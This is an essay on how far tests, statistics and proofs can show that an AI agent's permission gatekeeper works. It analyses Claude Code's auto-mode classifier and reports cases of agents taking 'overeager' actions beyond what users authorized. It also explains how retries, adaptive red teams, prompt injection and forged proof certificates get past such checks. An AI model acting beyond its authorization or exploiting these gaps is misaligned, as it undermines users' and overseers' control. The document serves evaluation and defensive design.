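Some rules have so few possible inputs that tests can cover them all. In one of Google's examples, an engineer writes a guardrail assuming that every request uses a network port numbered either up to 80 or above 1024. Tests at ports 80 and 8080 would pass, but Google's tool, which uses an SMT solver, gives port 81 as a counterexample. Testing all 65,536 port numbers would also find it.

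Even an exhaustive test covers only the environment in which it ran. *Exhaustive Testing is Not a Proof of Correctness* demonstrates this with a function that should return its input for whole numbers from −5 to 5, but whose body the programmer left empty. The program happened to give the right answer for all 11 inputs when compiled in the ordinary way, but with optimization switched on it returned 17 for an input of 5 and 1,322,972,520 for −5. The article suggests evaluating every input against a mathematical definition of the programming language instead of on a physical machine, which would turn an exhaustive test into a proof about the program.

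### Trying every small input

When the domain is too large to test in full, a tester can choose a maximum input size and run every input up to that size, which is called bounded exhaustive testing. For the payments gatekeeper, the tester might lower the payout limit to 2 cents and try every series of up to three requests with amounts from −2 to 4, for a total of 7 + 49 + 343 = 399 series. One of these is −1 followed by 3, which pays out 3 cents despite the 2-cent limit, so this suite finds the fault that the 20 larger tests missed.

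The results support a claim about larger inputs only when combined with the small-scope hypothesis, which says that most faults show up on some small input. The hypothesis is associated with Daniel Jackson, the designer of the modelling language Alloy. It is a generalization from experience with faulty programs, and it allows exceptions. For example, if a program stores `spent` as a 32-bit integer, a very large request can push the sum past the largest number the format can hold. The sum then wraps round to a negative number, and the gatekeeper approves the request. Tests limited to small inputs would miss this fault. To rule out such exceptions, the tester needs an argument about the particular program, such as a proof that any violation could be scaled down to one below the size limit.

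### Suites that are complete up to a number of states

The W-method builds a test suite that is complete for a precisely defined fault domain. It applies to finite-state machines, which are programs with finitely many states in which the current state and the input determine the output and the next state. M. P. Vasilevskii published the method in 1973, and Chow developed it independently in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978).

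In the notation of Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, the suite is

T = C · Σ^(≤k+1) · W

where the dots mean joining sequences end to end. C contains a sequence of inputs that leads to each state of the specification. Σ^(≤k+1) contains every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs. W contains sequences that tell the states apart, so that for any two states, at least one sequence in W gives different outputs. If the specification has n states and the program has at most m = n + k, then a program that passes T matches the specification on every input sequence, however long. Roughly speaking, the suite takes the program to each state, tries every input there, and then uses W to check that the program has moved to the right state.

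In a small example, a payments gatekeeper has a limit of 2 cents, and the agent can request only 1 or 2 cents at a time. The specification has three states, for totals of 0, 1 and 2. The empty series leads to total 0, a request for 1 leads to total 1, and a request for 2 leads to total 2. A request for 2 separates total 0 from the others, because the gatekeeper approves it only at total 0. A request for 1 separates total 1 from total 2. If the program has no extra states (k = 0), the formula gives every series of one, two or three requests. The longer series include the shorter ones, so the tester needs to run only the eight series of three. A program that passes these eight tests and has at most three states is correct for series of any length.

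A gatekeeper that approves everything from the fourth request onwards would also pass the eight tests. But it has to count requests, so it needs more than three states and falls outside the fault domain. Allowing for one extra state requires running all 16 series of four requests, and each further state doubles the number of series.

The bound on the number of states is therefore crucial, but it is hard to justify from outside the program. Chow was checking designs against informal specifications, and he left the bound on the correct version to human judgment. Vaandrager and Melse write that a tester who can't look inside a program usually has no sensible way to keep m small, because each additional yes/no variable can double the number of states. A tester with the source code can get a bound by multiplying together the number of values each variable can take. For the full payments gatekeeper,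 even with only positive amounts, this gives 100,001 states and 10 billion combinations of state and request. Chow's method also assumes that no counter influences what the program does next, unless its range is small enough to treat each value as a separate state. In the gatekeeper, the counter `spent` does influence what the program does next.

Vaandrager and Melse propose an assumption that may be easier to defend. The program may have any number of extra states, as long as it can reach each one within k inputs of a state reached by the sequences in C. They prove that W-method suites are also complete for this fault domain. For a model of an internet server program with 55 states and 13 inputs, setting k to 2 covers faulty versions with up to 9,309 states. They leave open how often real faulty programs satisfy the assumption.

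### Coverage and mutation scores

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that a test suite runs. Low coverage shows that the suite left part of the program untried, but full coverage shows only that every line or branch ran at least once, with some values. In the payments gatekeeper, a request for 60,000 followed by one for 50,000 is enough to run every line. The negative payment uses the approval branch, which the 20 tests ran more than a thousand times.

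Chow identified a type of error that branch coverage can miss, in which a program gives the right output but moves to the wrong state. Running every branch of the finite-state machine will reveal a wrong output for any combination of state and input, but a move to the wrong state may stay hidden until later. Suppose a programmer writes `spent = a` instead of `spent = spent + a`. A suite with requests for 60,000 and then 150,000 covers both branches and passes. But if the agent requests 60,000, 30,000 and 60,000, the faulty gatekeeper approves all three. Chow used 48 test sequences to find a subtle sequencing error in a published design for a process-control system, and reported that an arbitrary suite with full branch coverage could not have detected it.

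Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects errors. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `<` in place of `<=`. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. The 20 tests do well by this standard. They catch the `<` mutant because one test includes a request for exactly 100,000 cents. They also catch mutants that raise the limit to 100,001 or never update `spent`.

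A mutant that fails a correct test can't be the correct program. If every mutant fails, and the tester knows that the correct program is either the original or one of its mutants, then the original is correct. Testers rarely know this. The correct payments gatekeeper, for example, contains a check that `a` is positive, which mutation tools are unlikely to add because they mostly alter existing code. A high mutation score is still a good reason to prefer one suite to another. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments in which Felix Hübner and colleagues planted faults in an airbag controller and a speed monitor. Suites from the W-method and a close relative detected considerably more faults than conventional random testing, even when the faulty programs lay outside the fault domain.

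### Generating inputs automatically

In property-based testing, the tester writes a condition that should hold for all inputs, and a tool generates inputs to find one that violates it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) describes the method of Hypothesis, a popular tool he maintains, as randomized search. Fuzzing is similar, but a fuzzer usually feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes or other obvious failures. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches and build new inputs from those that reach new parts.

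These tools can try millions of inputs that nobody would think of, but the tester still chooses the range they draw from. Suppose a tool generates pairs of payment requests and checks that the money leaving the account never exceeds the limit. It will never find the fault if it picks amounts from 1 to 200,000, but if it picks them evenly from −200,000 to 200,000, about one pair in eleven violates the condition, so a hundred pairs would almost certainly include a violation.

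Random testing that finds no failures shows only that the program worked on the inputs tried. A million different series of three payments would be one billionth of the 10¹⁵ in the table above. Gladman and colleagues distinguish between testing every input and testing a sample when they report the largest error in each mathematical function. For 32-bit functions of one number, they tried every input, so their figure is an upper bound on the error. For 64-bit functions, they repeatedly split the range of inputs, tried at least a million random values in each part and searched further where the errors were largest. They report those results only as lower bounds, since an untested input might give a larger error. Random tests can support a statistical claim about how often a program fails, but only if the tester chooses the inputs suitably.

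## What passing tests says about the failure rate

A statistical claim about how often a gatekeeper fails is weaker than a proof, but a tester can calculate exactly how much weaker.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a gatekeeper fails on a fraction p of the calls it receives. A tester draws n calls at random from the same kind of use, with each draw independent of the others. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

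(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were higher than this value, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below it. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Tests, all passed | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Rule of three | Chance that a gate failing on 0.1% of calls passes them all |
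|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 98% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% | 94% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.0% | 74% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

A gate that fails on one call in 1,000 will almost certainly pass 20 tests. Over 1,000 calls in deployment, the probability that it fails at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. An agent that makes a few hundred tool calls a day would reach 1,000 calls within a week.

Medical researchers use the same formula when a small trial produces no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the example of a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%, but they can't conclude that the treatment is harmless.

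The 95% means that someone who always calculates bounds this way will state a false one at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this gate's failure rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the tests.

The tester also has to decide which calls to count. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 2,995 calls will contain about three harmful ones. If the gate handles every call correctly, the tester can conclude that its overall failure rate is below 0.1%, but with only three harmful calls in the sample, the tester can conclude only that its false negative rate is below 63%. To measure false negatives, testers need a collection of harmful actions, which they usually have to assemble or invent.

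### What the bound assumes

The formula treats the tests as independent, but testers often write many variations on a few templates, and a gate that handles one variation correctly will probably handle the others too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of tests, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With ten tests per template and a correlation of 0.1, 299 tests count as about 157 independent tests, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. Kaur describes this as a first approximation and recommends modeling the correlation for exact work.

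A test count can mislead if it uses the wrong unit. In a published safety test of its model Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but it counted prompts. Kaur points out that users receive responses, and that nobody can work out the rate per response from the published figures. For the payments gatekeeper, the natural unit is a whole session, even one with 1,001 requests, because all the requests in a session share one running total.

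The tests must also resemble real use. The 20 tests in the previous section don't support the 13.9% bound, because the tester picked them by hand. Passing every test drawn from one distribution of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate under another, because all the failures could be on inputs that are rare in the tests and common in use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of word overlap, the test prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries, so the test sets don't represent ordinary traffic. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

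Scoring errors also weaken the bound. If the person or program judging the results notices only half of the failures, a clean run of 299 tests limits the rate of noticed failures to 1%, so the true rate could be 2%. The measured rate also depends on how the judge defines failure, since a judge who counts borderline cases will measure a higher rate on the same system than one who doesn't.

Finally, the system must stay the same. Suppose one of 299 tests fails, and an engineer repairs the gate and runs the same tests again. A second run with no failures doesn't support the 1% bound, because the engineer knew those tests when making the repair, so the tester needs a fresh sample. A company that replaces the model inside a model-based gatekeeper also has to start testing again. Replacing the agent's model can make this necessary too, even if the gatekeeper doesn't change, because the new agent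 may propose different actions.

### Where chance enters when the gate is deterministic

The payments gatekeeper can have a failure rate even though it always gives the same answers to the same series of requests. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, but its errors occur unpredictably because its surroundings supply inputs unpredictably. A failure rate therefore describes a program together with a source of inputs. On pairs of requests, for example, the gatekeeper's rate is zero if every amount is positive, but about one in eleven for the mix of positive and negative amounts in the previous section.

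An agent's inputs to the gatekeeper also depend on the gatekeeper's earlier answers, because an agent often tries something else after a refusal. If the gatekeeper misses 1% of harmful actions and an agent makes 100 different attempts at the same harmful goal, the probability that at least one gets through is about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. A tester who samples only first attempts will miss this effect.

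An adversary changes the inputs even more. Someone who finds one request that the gate handles wrongly can send it every time, so a failure rate of one in a million under ordinary use gives little protection. Companies therefore hire red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A red team that makes 100 attempts, each based on the results of the last, has run one trial by Kaur's reckoning, because the attempts are not independent. A second trial requires starting again with a different team (or, for an automated attack, a different random seed) and no information from the first.

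One such trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a red team would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a particular system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a tester using a fixed set of prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean results to get as much evidence. But if the red team would also break 85% of acceptable systems, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Interpreting a red team's results therefore requires its success rates against both unsafe and acceptable systems, and Kaur found that companies almost never report even the first.

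### Limits on claims of very high reliability

Some equipment in civil aircraft must have a probability of failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a stricter requirement, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average. A tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take three times as long, with no failures during that time.

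They also examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, which then vote on each answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, if a company puts two gatekeepers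 in a row and each misses 10% of harmful actions, together they miss 1% only if their misses are independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that testing, redundancy and a record of good engineering practice could support stronger claims together than separately, but would still fall short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. Later authors credited them with a fixed limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set one in a follow-up article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can carry out.

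Testing speed matters for gatekeepers because some of them can be tested very quickly. Butler and Finelli assume a system that handles ten inputs a second and can't be tested any faster. If the system instead received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall to 1.32 years. The compiled rules in *NOMOS* take about three microseconds per decision, so they could be tested on three billion decisions in two and a half hours, which is enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion. The same number of decisions would take 95 years of computing time for a model-based gatekeeper that needed one second for each.

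Whoever tests the cheap gatekeeper must also generate three billion requests that resemble real use and have a program judge all the answers. If that program overlooks a rare kind of failure, more tests won't reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that when computers are fast enough that the number of tests is no longer the main limit, doubts about the test equipment and the judge become more important.

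Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic about measuring reliability, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can do it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A system may also be very reliable even if nobody can demonstrate that in advance. Strigini (2025) noted in a workshop talk that scheduled air travel has been remarkably safe.

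### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian statistics gives the probability that the gate is good enough, which is what many people want from a test. The calculation requires a prior, which describes how likely the tester thought each failure rate was before the tests.

One simple prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the rate is below x is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. With 20 clean tests, the tester can be 95% sure that the rate is below 13.3%, which is close to the figure given earlier. The chance that the next call fails is 1/(n + 2), or 4.5% after 20 clean tests. This prior is pessimistic for most software because it assumes, before any testing, a 50% chance that the gate fails on more than half of its calls.

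Other priors can give very different results. Suppose a manager thinks a gate either never fails or fails on 1% of calls. The table shows the probability that the gate is faulty after a series of tests without a failure.

| Probability of a faulty gate before testing | After 20 clean tests | After 299 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 88% | 31% |

After both managers see the same 299 clean tests, the one who began with more doubt still puts the probability of a faulty gate at nearly one in three. If a faulty gate would fail on only 0.1% of calls, even the first manager would put that probability at 43%.

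Kaur connects this calculation to how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the system is unsafe. Release is then justified only once the tests have lowered those odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 tests without a failure if an unsafe system fails 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5%, and 9,204 if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

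A prior can also include evidence other than tests. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice and proofs that certain faults are absent raise the probability that a program never fails, but are little help in judging whether it fails once in 1,000 calls or once in a million. An engineer with a convincing proof can therefore start with a high probability of zero failures, which passing tests then raise further.

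### Anthropic's permission classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a model-based classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders. It wrongly refused 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees.

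The first figure is the most relevant to everyday use, but it comes from the smallest sample. Nine misses out of 52 would be 17.3%. Even if the 52 actions were a random sample of overeager behaviour, the exact 95% interval for the classifier's miss rate would run from about 8% to 30%.

The 52 overeager actions weren't a random sample. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. The classifier has a quick first stage, tuned to block too much, and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first stage flags. Anthropic tuned the first stage against these same actions and compared alternative designs on them, so results on new actions could be somewhat worse. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for either of these problems.

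The second stage reduced wrongful refusals from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of missed overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. Even at a rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 100 harmless calls has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful refusal if errors are independent. A wrongful refusal usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason for it and can try another approach.

Retries matter more when the action is harmful. Claude Code stops the agent, or asks the user, after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If an agent made three independent attempts at an overeager action, and the classifier had a 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 43% of the time. This figure only illustrates why the limit exists, because real attempts are unlikely to be independent and the agent is told to look for a safer path after each refusal.

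### An independent test with a very different result

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts about maintaining software systems. The prompts made the user's goal clear but left open which items the agent could change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81% of the harmful ones, with a 95% interval from 73.8% to 87.4%.

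Part of the gap arises because the figures cover different sets of actions. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% were of a kind that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Among the 160 it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions and wrongly refused 31.9% of the harmless ones. Both rates are still far above Anthropic's.

The intervals for 17% and 81% are far apart, so chance can't explain the difference. But a false negative rate is an average over a particular set of harmful actions, and the two sets differ. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Ji and colleagues built their whole test around unclear consent. If 16% of overeager actions in ordinary use were as ambiguous as theirs, and the classifier missed 81% of those and 5% of the rest, it would miss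 17% overall, as Anthropic reported. The 16% and 5% are invented, but they show that both results can be correct. Ji and colleagues also attribute the difference to the workload and say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's.

For a company choosing a gatekeeper, it matters which collection looks more like its own work. If its employees often give short, vague instructions about shared systems, the 17% figure is probably too optimistic.

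### The comparison with human reviewers

Whether a miss rate is acceptable also depends on how often the alternative misses. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused.

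The table lists the classifier's false negative rates on Anthropic's three collections of harmful actions alongside auto mode's overall rate in the study by Ji and colleagues. That overall rate includes actions the classifier never reviewed. The intervals in the first, second and fourth rows were calculated as if every case were independent.

| Harmful actions | False negatives | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
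| 52 overeager actions from employees' sessions (Anthropic) | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| Actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 81% | 74% to 87% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 11% | 9% to 13% |

Anthropic also changed the classifier during 2026, so the rows don't all describe the same system.

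The comparison with people is strong evidence that the classifier outperforms a distracted reviewer on obvious dangers. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The study is weaker evidence that the classifier outperforms careful owners of important systems. The testers were not working on their own projects, where a mistake would have had consequences for them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and the classifier may do better on those than on ambiguous ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

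Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work they did. A model graded the harm, so some of the scores may be wrong.

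Another of Anthropic's tests handled the problem of repairs well. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, attacked the classifier and shared some of the successful attacks, which Anthropic used to improve it. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate for real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

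Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the zero-failure bound would put the success rate for attacks of this kind below 0.4% with 95% confidence. If the ten runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent tests, and the bound would be 4.1%. The attacks had been optimized against an older model, so neither bound covers an attacker who adapts to the current one. The result is also weak evidence about the classifier itself, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with auto mode's protections switched off. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would all fail about half the time.

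## What a proof about a gatekeeper or a verifier says

Tests of the payments gatekeeper can put an upper bound on how often it is likely to fail in a particular kind of use. A proof can show that the gatekeeper never breaks the spending limit, whatever requests it receives, because the proof is based on its code rather than a sample of its answers. Attempting the proof also exposes the fault with negative payments that 20 sensible tests missed.

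### Proving the spending limit

Let `paid` be the money that has left the account. Both `paid` and `spent`, the gatekeeper's own running total, start at 0. When the gatekeeper approves an amount `a`, the payment service pays it out if it is positive and ignores it if it is negative. The theorem to prove is:

*For every finite series of requests, `paid` is at most 100,000 after the gatekeeper has answered the last one.*

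A series can end at any request, so the theorem also covers every moment in a longer run.

Nobody can check infinitely many series of requests one at a time, so the proof uses induction. The prover looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every request preserves. It therefore holds after one request, after two, and so on for a series of any length.

The obvious candidate is the theorem's own condition, `paid` ≤ 100,000. It holds at the start, but a request might not preserve it. If `paid` were 100,000 while `spent` was 0, the gatekeeper would approve another payment. The system may never reach such a state, but the candidate doesn't rule it out. The invariant also has to connect the two totals:

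`spent` = `paid` and `paid` ≤ 100,000

At the start, both totals are 0, so this holds. Now suppose it holds before a request for `a`. There are three cases:

- The gatekeeper refuses. Neither total changes, so the invariant still holds.
- The gatekeeper approves and `a` is zero or positive. Both totals rise by `a`, so they are still equal. The gatekeeper has checked that the new `spent` is at most 100,000, so the same is true of `paid`.
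- The gatekeeper approves and `a` is negative. `spent` falls but `paid` stays the same, so they are no longer equal, and the proof fails.

A failed step may mean that the program is faulty or only that the prover chose the wrong invariant. To find out which, the prover looks for a series of requests that leads from the start, through the failed step, to a real violation. Here, −50,000 followed by 150,000 is such a series, as in the earlier section on tests. Because the theorem covers every whole number, the negative payment came up without the prover having to think of trying one.

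The repaired gatekeeper approves a request only if `a` is positive and `spent + a` is at most the limit. It rejects every negative amount, so the third case can't occur and the proof is complete.

The equality is stricter than necessary. If the bank declines a payment that the gatekeeper has approved, `spent` will be larger than `paid`. The weaker invariant `paid` ≤ `spent` ≤ 100,000 still holds in that case and is enough to prove the same theorem.

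### The theorem in Lean

Here are the repaired gatekeeper and the theorem in Lean, with dots in place of the proof:

```
def limit : Int := 100000

structure State where
  spent : Int      -- the gatekeeper's running total
  paid  : Int      -- the money that has left the account

def step (s : State) (a : Int) : State :=
  if 0 < a ∧ s.spent + a ≤ limit then
    { spent := s.spent + a, paid := s.paid + max a 0 }
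  else s

def run (requests : List Int) : State :=
  requests.foldl step { spent := 0, paid := 0 }

theorem within_limit :
    ∀ requests : List Int, (run requests).paid ≤ limit := by ...
```

The function `step` handles one request, and `run` applies it to a whole list in order. `max a 0` represents a payment service that ignores negative amounts. ∧ means "and", and ∀ means "for all". The last two lines mean that, for every list of whole numbers, if the gatekeeper starts from zero and treats the numbers as payment requests in order, the money paid out is at most the limit.

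The list may be empty or have a billion entries, and the numbers may be negative or very large. Without the ∀, the statement would be a test of one list, such as `(run [60000, 50000, 40000]).paid ≤ limit`, which Lean can prove by calculating the answer.

The theorem covers every list, but only for a limit of 100,000. A theorem covering every limit as well would be false unless it required the limit to be non-negative, because with a limit of −1 the account would already be over the limit before any request. The theorem also doesn't apply to a program that stores its totals in 32 bits, because Lean's `Int` type has no largest value.

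A proof also depends on the gatekeeper's starting state. If the gatekeeper restarts and reads its totals from a file, a theorem about starting from zero no longer applies. The prover can instead show that the limit holds from any state that satisfies the invariant. *PerMIT* (2026), which presents a way to protect an agent's long-term memory from attackers, has both types of theorem. One guarantees the integrity of the agent's actions when the agent starts with an empty memory, and the other when it starts from any state that satisfies the invariant.

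### Policy, engine and mediation

In the Lean code, the spending rule is part of the program. In many products, an administrator instead writes a policy, and a general-purpose engine applies it to each request. "The agent can't overspend" then combines three claims, each needing its own evidence.

| Claim | For payments | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The policy has a property | For every series of requests, if each decision follows the policy, `paid` stays within the limit | The policy doesn't require positive amounts |
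| The engine is correct | For every policy and every request, the engine gives the answer that the policy language defines | The engine treats "at most" as "less than" in some cases |
| Mediation is complete | For every payment that leaves the account, the engine approved that payment first | The agent knows the card number and pays through a web browser |

A proof about the engine covers every policy, so all the engine's users can rely on it. But a correct engine will apply even a bad policy exactly as written, so if the rule lacks the sign check, the company will still lose its money. A proof about the policy has to be redone or at least rechecked whenever someone changes the policy. Mediation usually depends on network settings and on who holds which passwords, so neither proof covers it.

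*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a design in which developers write an agent's policy as ordinary Lean definitions, which the system compiles and runs. A theorem about the policy therefore applies to the code that makes the decisions, although the guarantee still depends on the compiler. One rule permits a change at most once, even if the agent retries after an unclear response. Lean checks all the proofs when developers build the policy, so tool calls don't have to wait for a proof.

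*PerMIT* lists in an appendix which theorems Lean checked and which were proved only on paper. For two optional features, Lean checked the gate's behaviour but not how the gate fits into the rest of the system.

### One request, k requests or any number

An SMT solver can do part of this work automatically. What its answer covers depends on the question.

Suppose a policy permits any payment under $500. An engineer uses the solver to look for a request of $500 or more that the policy would permit, and the solver proves that none exists. The proof covers every possible request, but only one at a time, so an agent could still make 100 payments of $499.

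In bounded model checking, the engineer chooses a number k and joins k copies of the program's step into one formula. The solver then looks for k requests that lead to a violation. For the original payments gatekeeper with k = 1, it finds nothing, because a first payment can't exceed the limit. With k = 2, it finds a negative request followed by a large one. If it finds no violation for the repaired gatekeeper with k = 10, then no series of up to ten requests can cause one, whatever the amounts. That is far more than any test suite could cover, but an 11th request could still cause a violation. A faulty gatekeeper that approves everything from its 1,002nd request onwards would pass this check for every k up to 1,001.

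To cover series of any length, the engineer can use the solver to check one step of the induction, searching for values of `spent`, `paid` and `a` for which the invariant holds before the request and fails after it. For the original gatekeeper, the solver can return totals of 0 and a request for −1. For the repaired one, it proves that no such values exist. Together with the check that the invariant holds at the start, this proves the theorem for all series.

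| Method | A clean result covers |
|---|---|
| Solving for one decision | Every request, taken alone |
| Bounded model checking | Every series of up to k requests from the starting state |
| Induction | Every series of any length from the starting state |

A bounded check can also be complete if the engineer knows that every reachable state can be reached within k steps. In the repaired gatekeeper, one request is enough to reach any total up to the limit. But the engineer needs the invariant to know that no other states are reachable, so the induction is hard to avoid.

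Bounded checks are useful for finding faults quickly, because a violation comes with the series of requests that causes it. When Sistla and colleagues check a policy in Lean, they either prove by induction that it is safe for traces of any length or find a trace that reaches a bad state and prove that it does.

### Soundness and completeness

When a solver reports that no violation exists, the engineer has to trust a large and complicated program. Some solvers therefore also produce a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a smaller program can check. The smaller program is a verifier, and people can prove theorems about it too. If C is the condition that the verifier checks, its two main properties are:

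- Soundness: for every x, if the verifier accepts x, then x meets C.
- Completeness: for every x, if x meets C, then the verifier accepts x.

Suppose a verifier receives a list of all the payments an agent plans to make and should accept it if every amount is positive and the total is at most 100,000 cents. A version that adds up only the first 1,000 payments is not sound, because it can accept a list whose total is too high. A version that rejects every list with more than 1,000 payments is sound but not complete. Engineers usually insist on soundness and tolerate some incompleteness, because a wrongful rejection often means only that the agent has to try again.

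For some conditions, no verifier can have both properties and always give an answer. For example, Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever make a payment. A verifier can avoid this problem by requiring a proof along with the program and checking only whether the proof is valid.

A sound verifier makes it safe to use the output of a program that nobody has proved correct. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the original C program does. Nobody has proved the correctness of the part that decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, but a verified validator checks each of its results. If a result is wrong, compilation stops rather than producing a faulty program.

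An unsound verifier can be worse than none, because people trust what it accepts. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel after a safety check, and a system called BCF uses proof certificates to support this check. *Keel* (2026) presents a replacement and reports an attempt to prove that BCF's rules were sound. The proof of one lemma failed. The rule involved treated a true formula and a false one as equivalent, so a forger could use it to prove anything. The paper describes a 13-step certificate that uses this false equation. In tests, Linux accepted forged certificates with BCF's checker and rejected them with Keel.

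### Lean's kernel

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step of a proof, is a verifier. The person or AI model that wrote the proof doesn't have to be reliable. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) relies on this principle, known as the de Bruijn criterion, which says that if a small, independent program rechecks every proof, people have to trust only that program and the statement of the theorem.

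This became especially important in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and announced the next day that it had "full confidence" in the result.

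#### Missing proofs and extra axioms

A valid proof can still rest on assumptions that nobody has proved. Lean users write `sorry` in place of a missing part of a proof, and Lean treats the gap as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean's editor can show a theorem as proved even if an earlier result it depends on contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. For an ordinary proof, it should list nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

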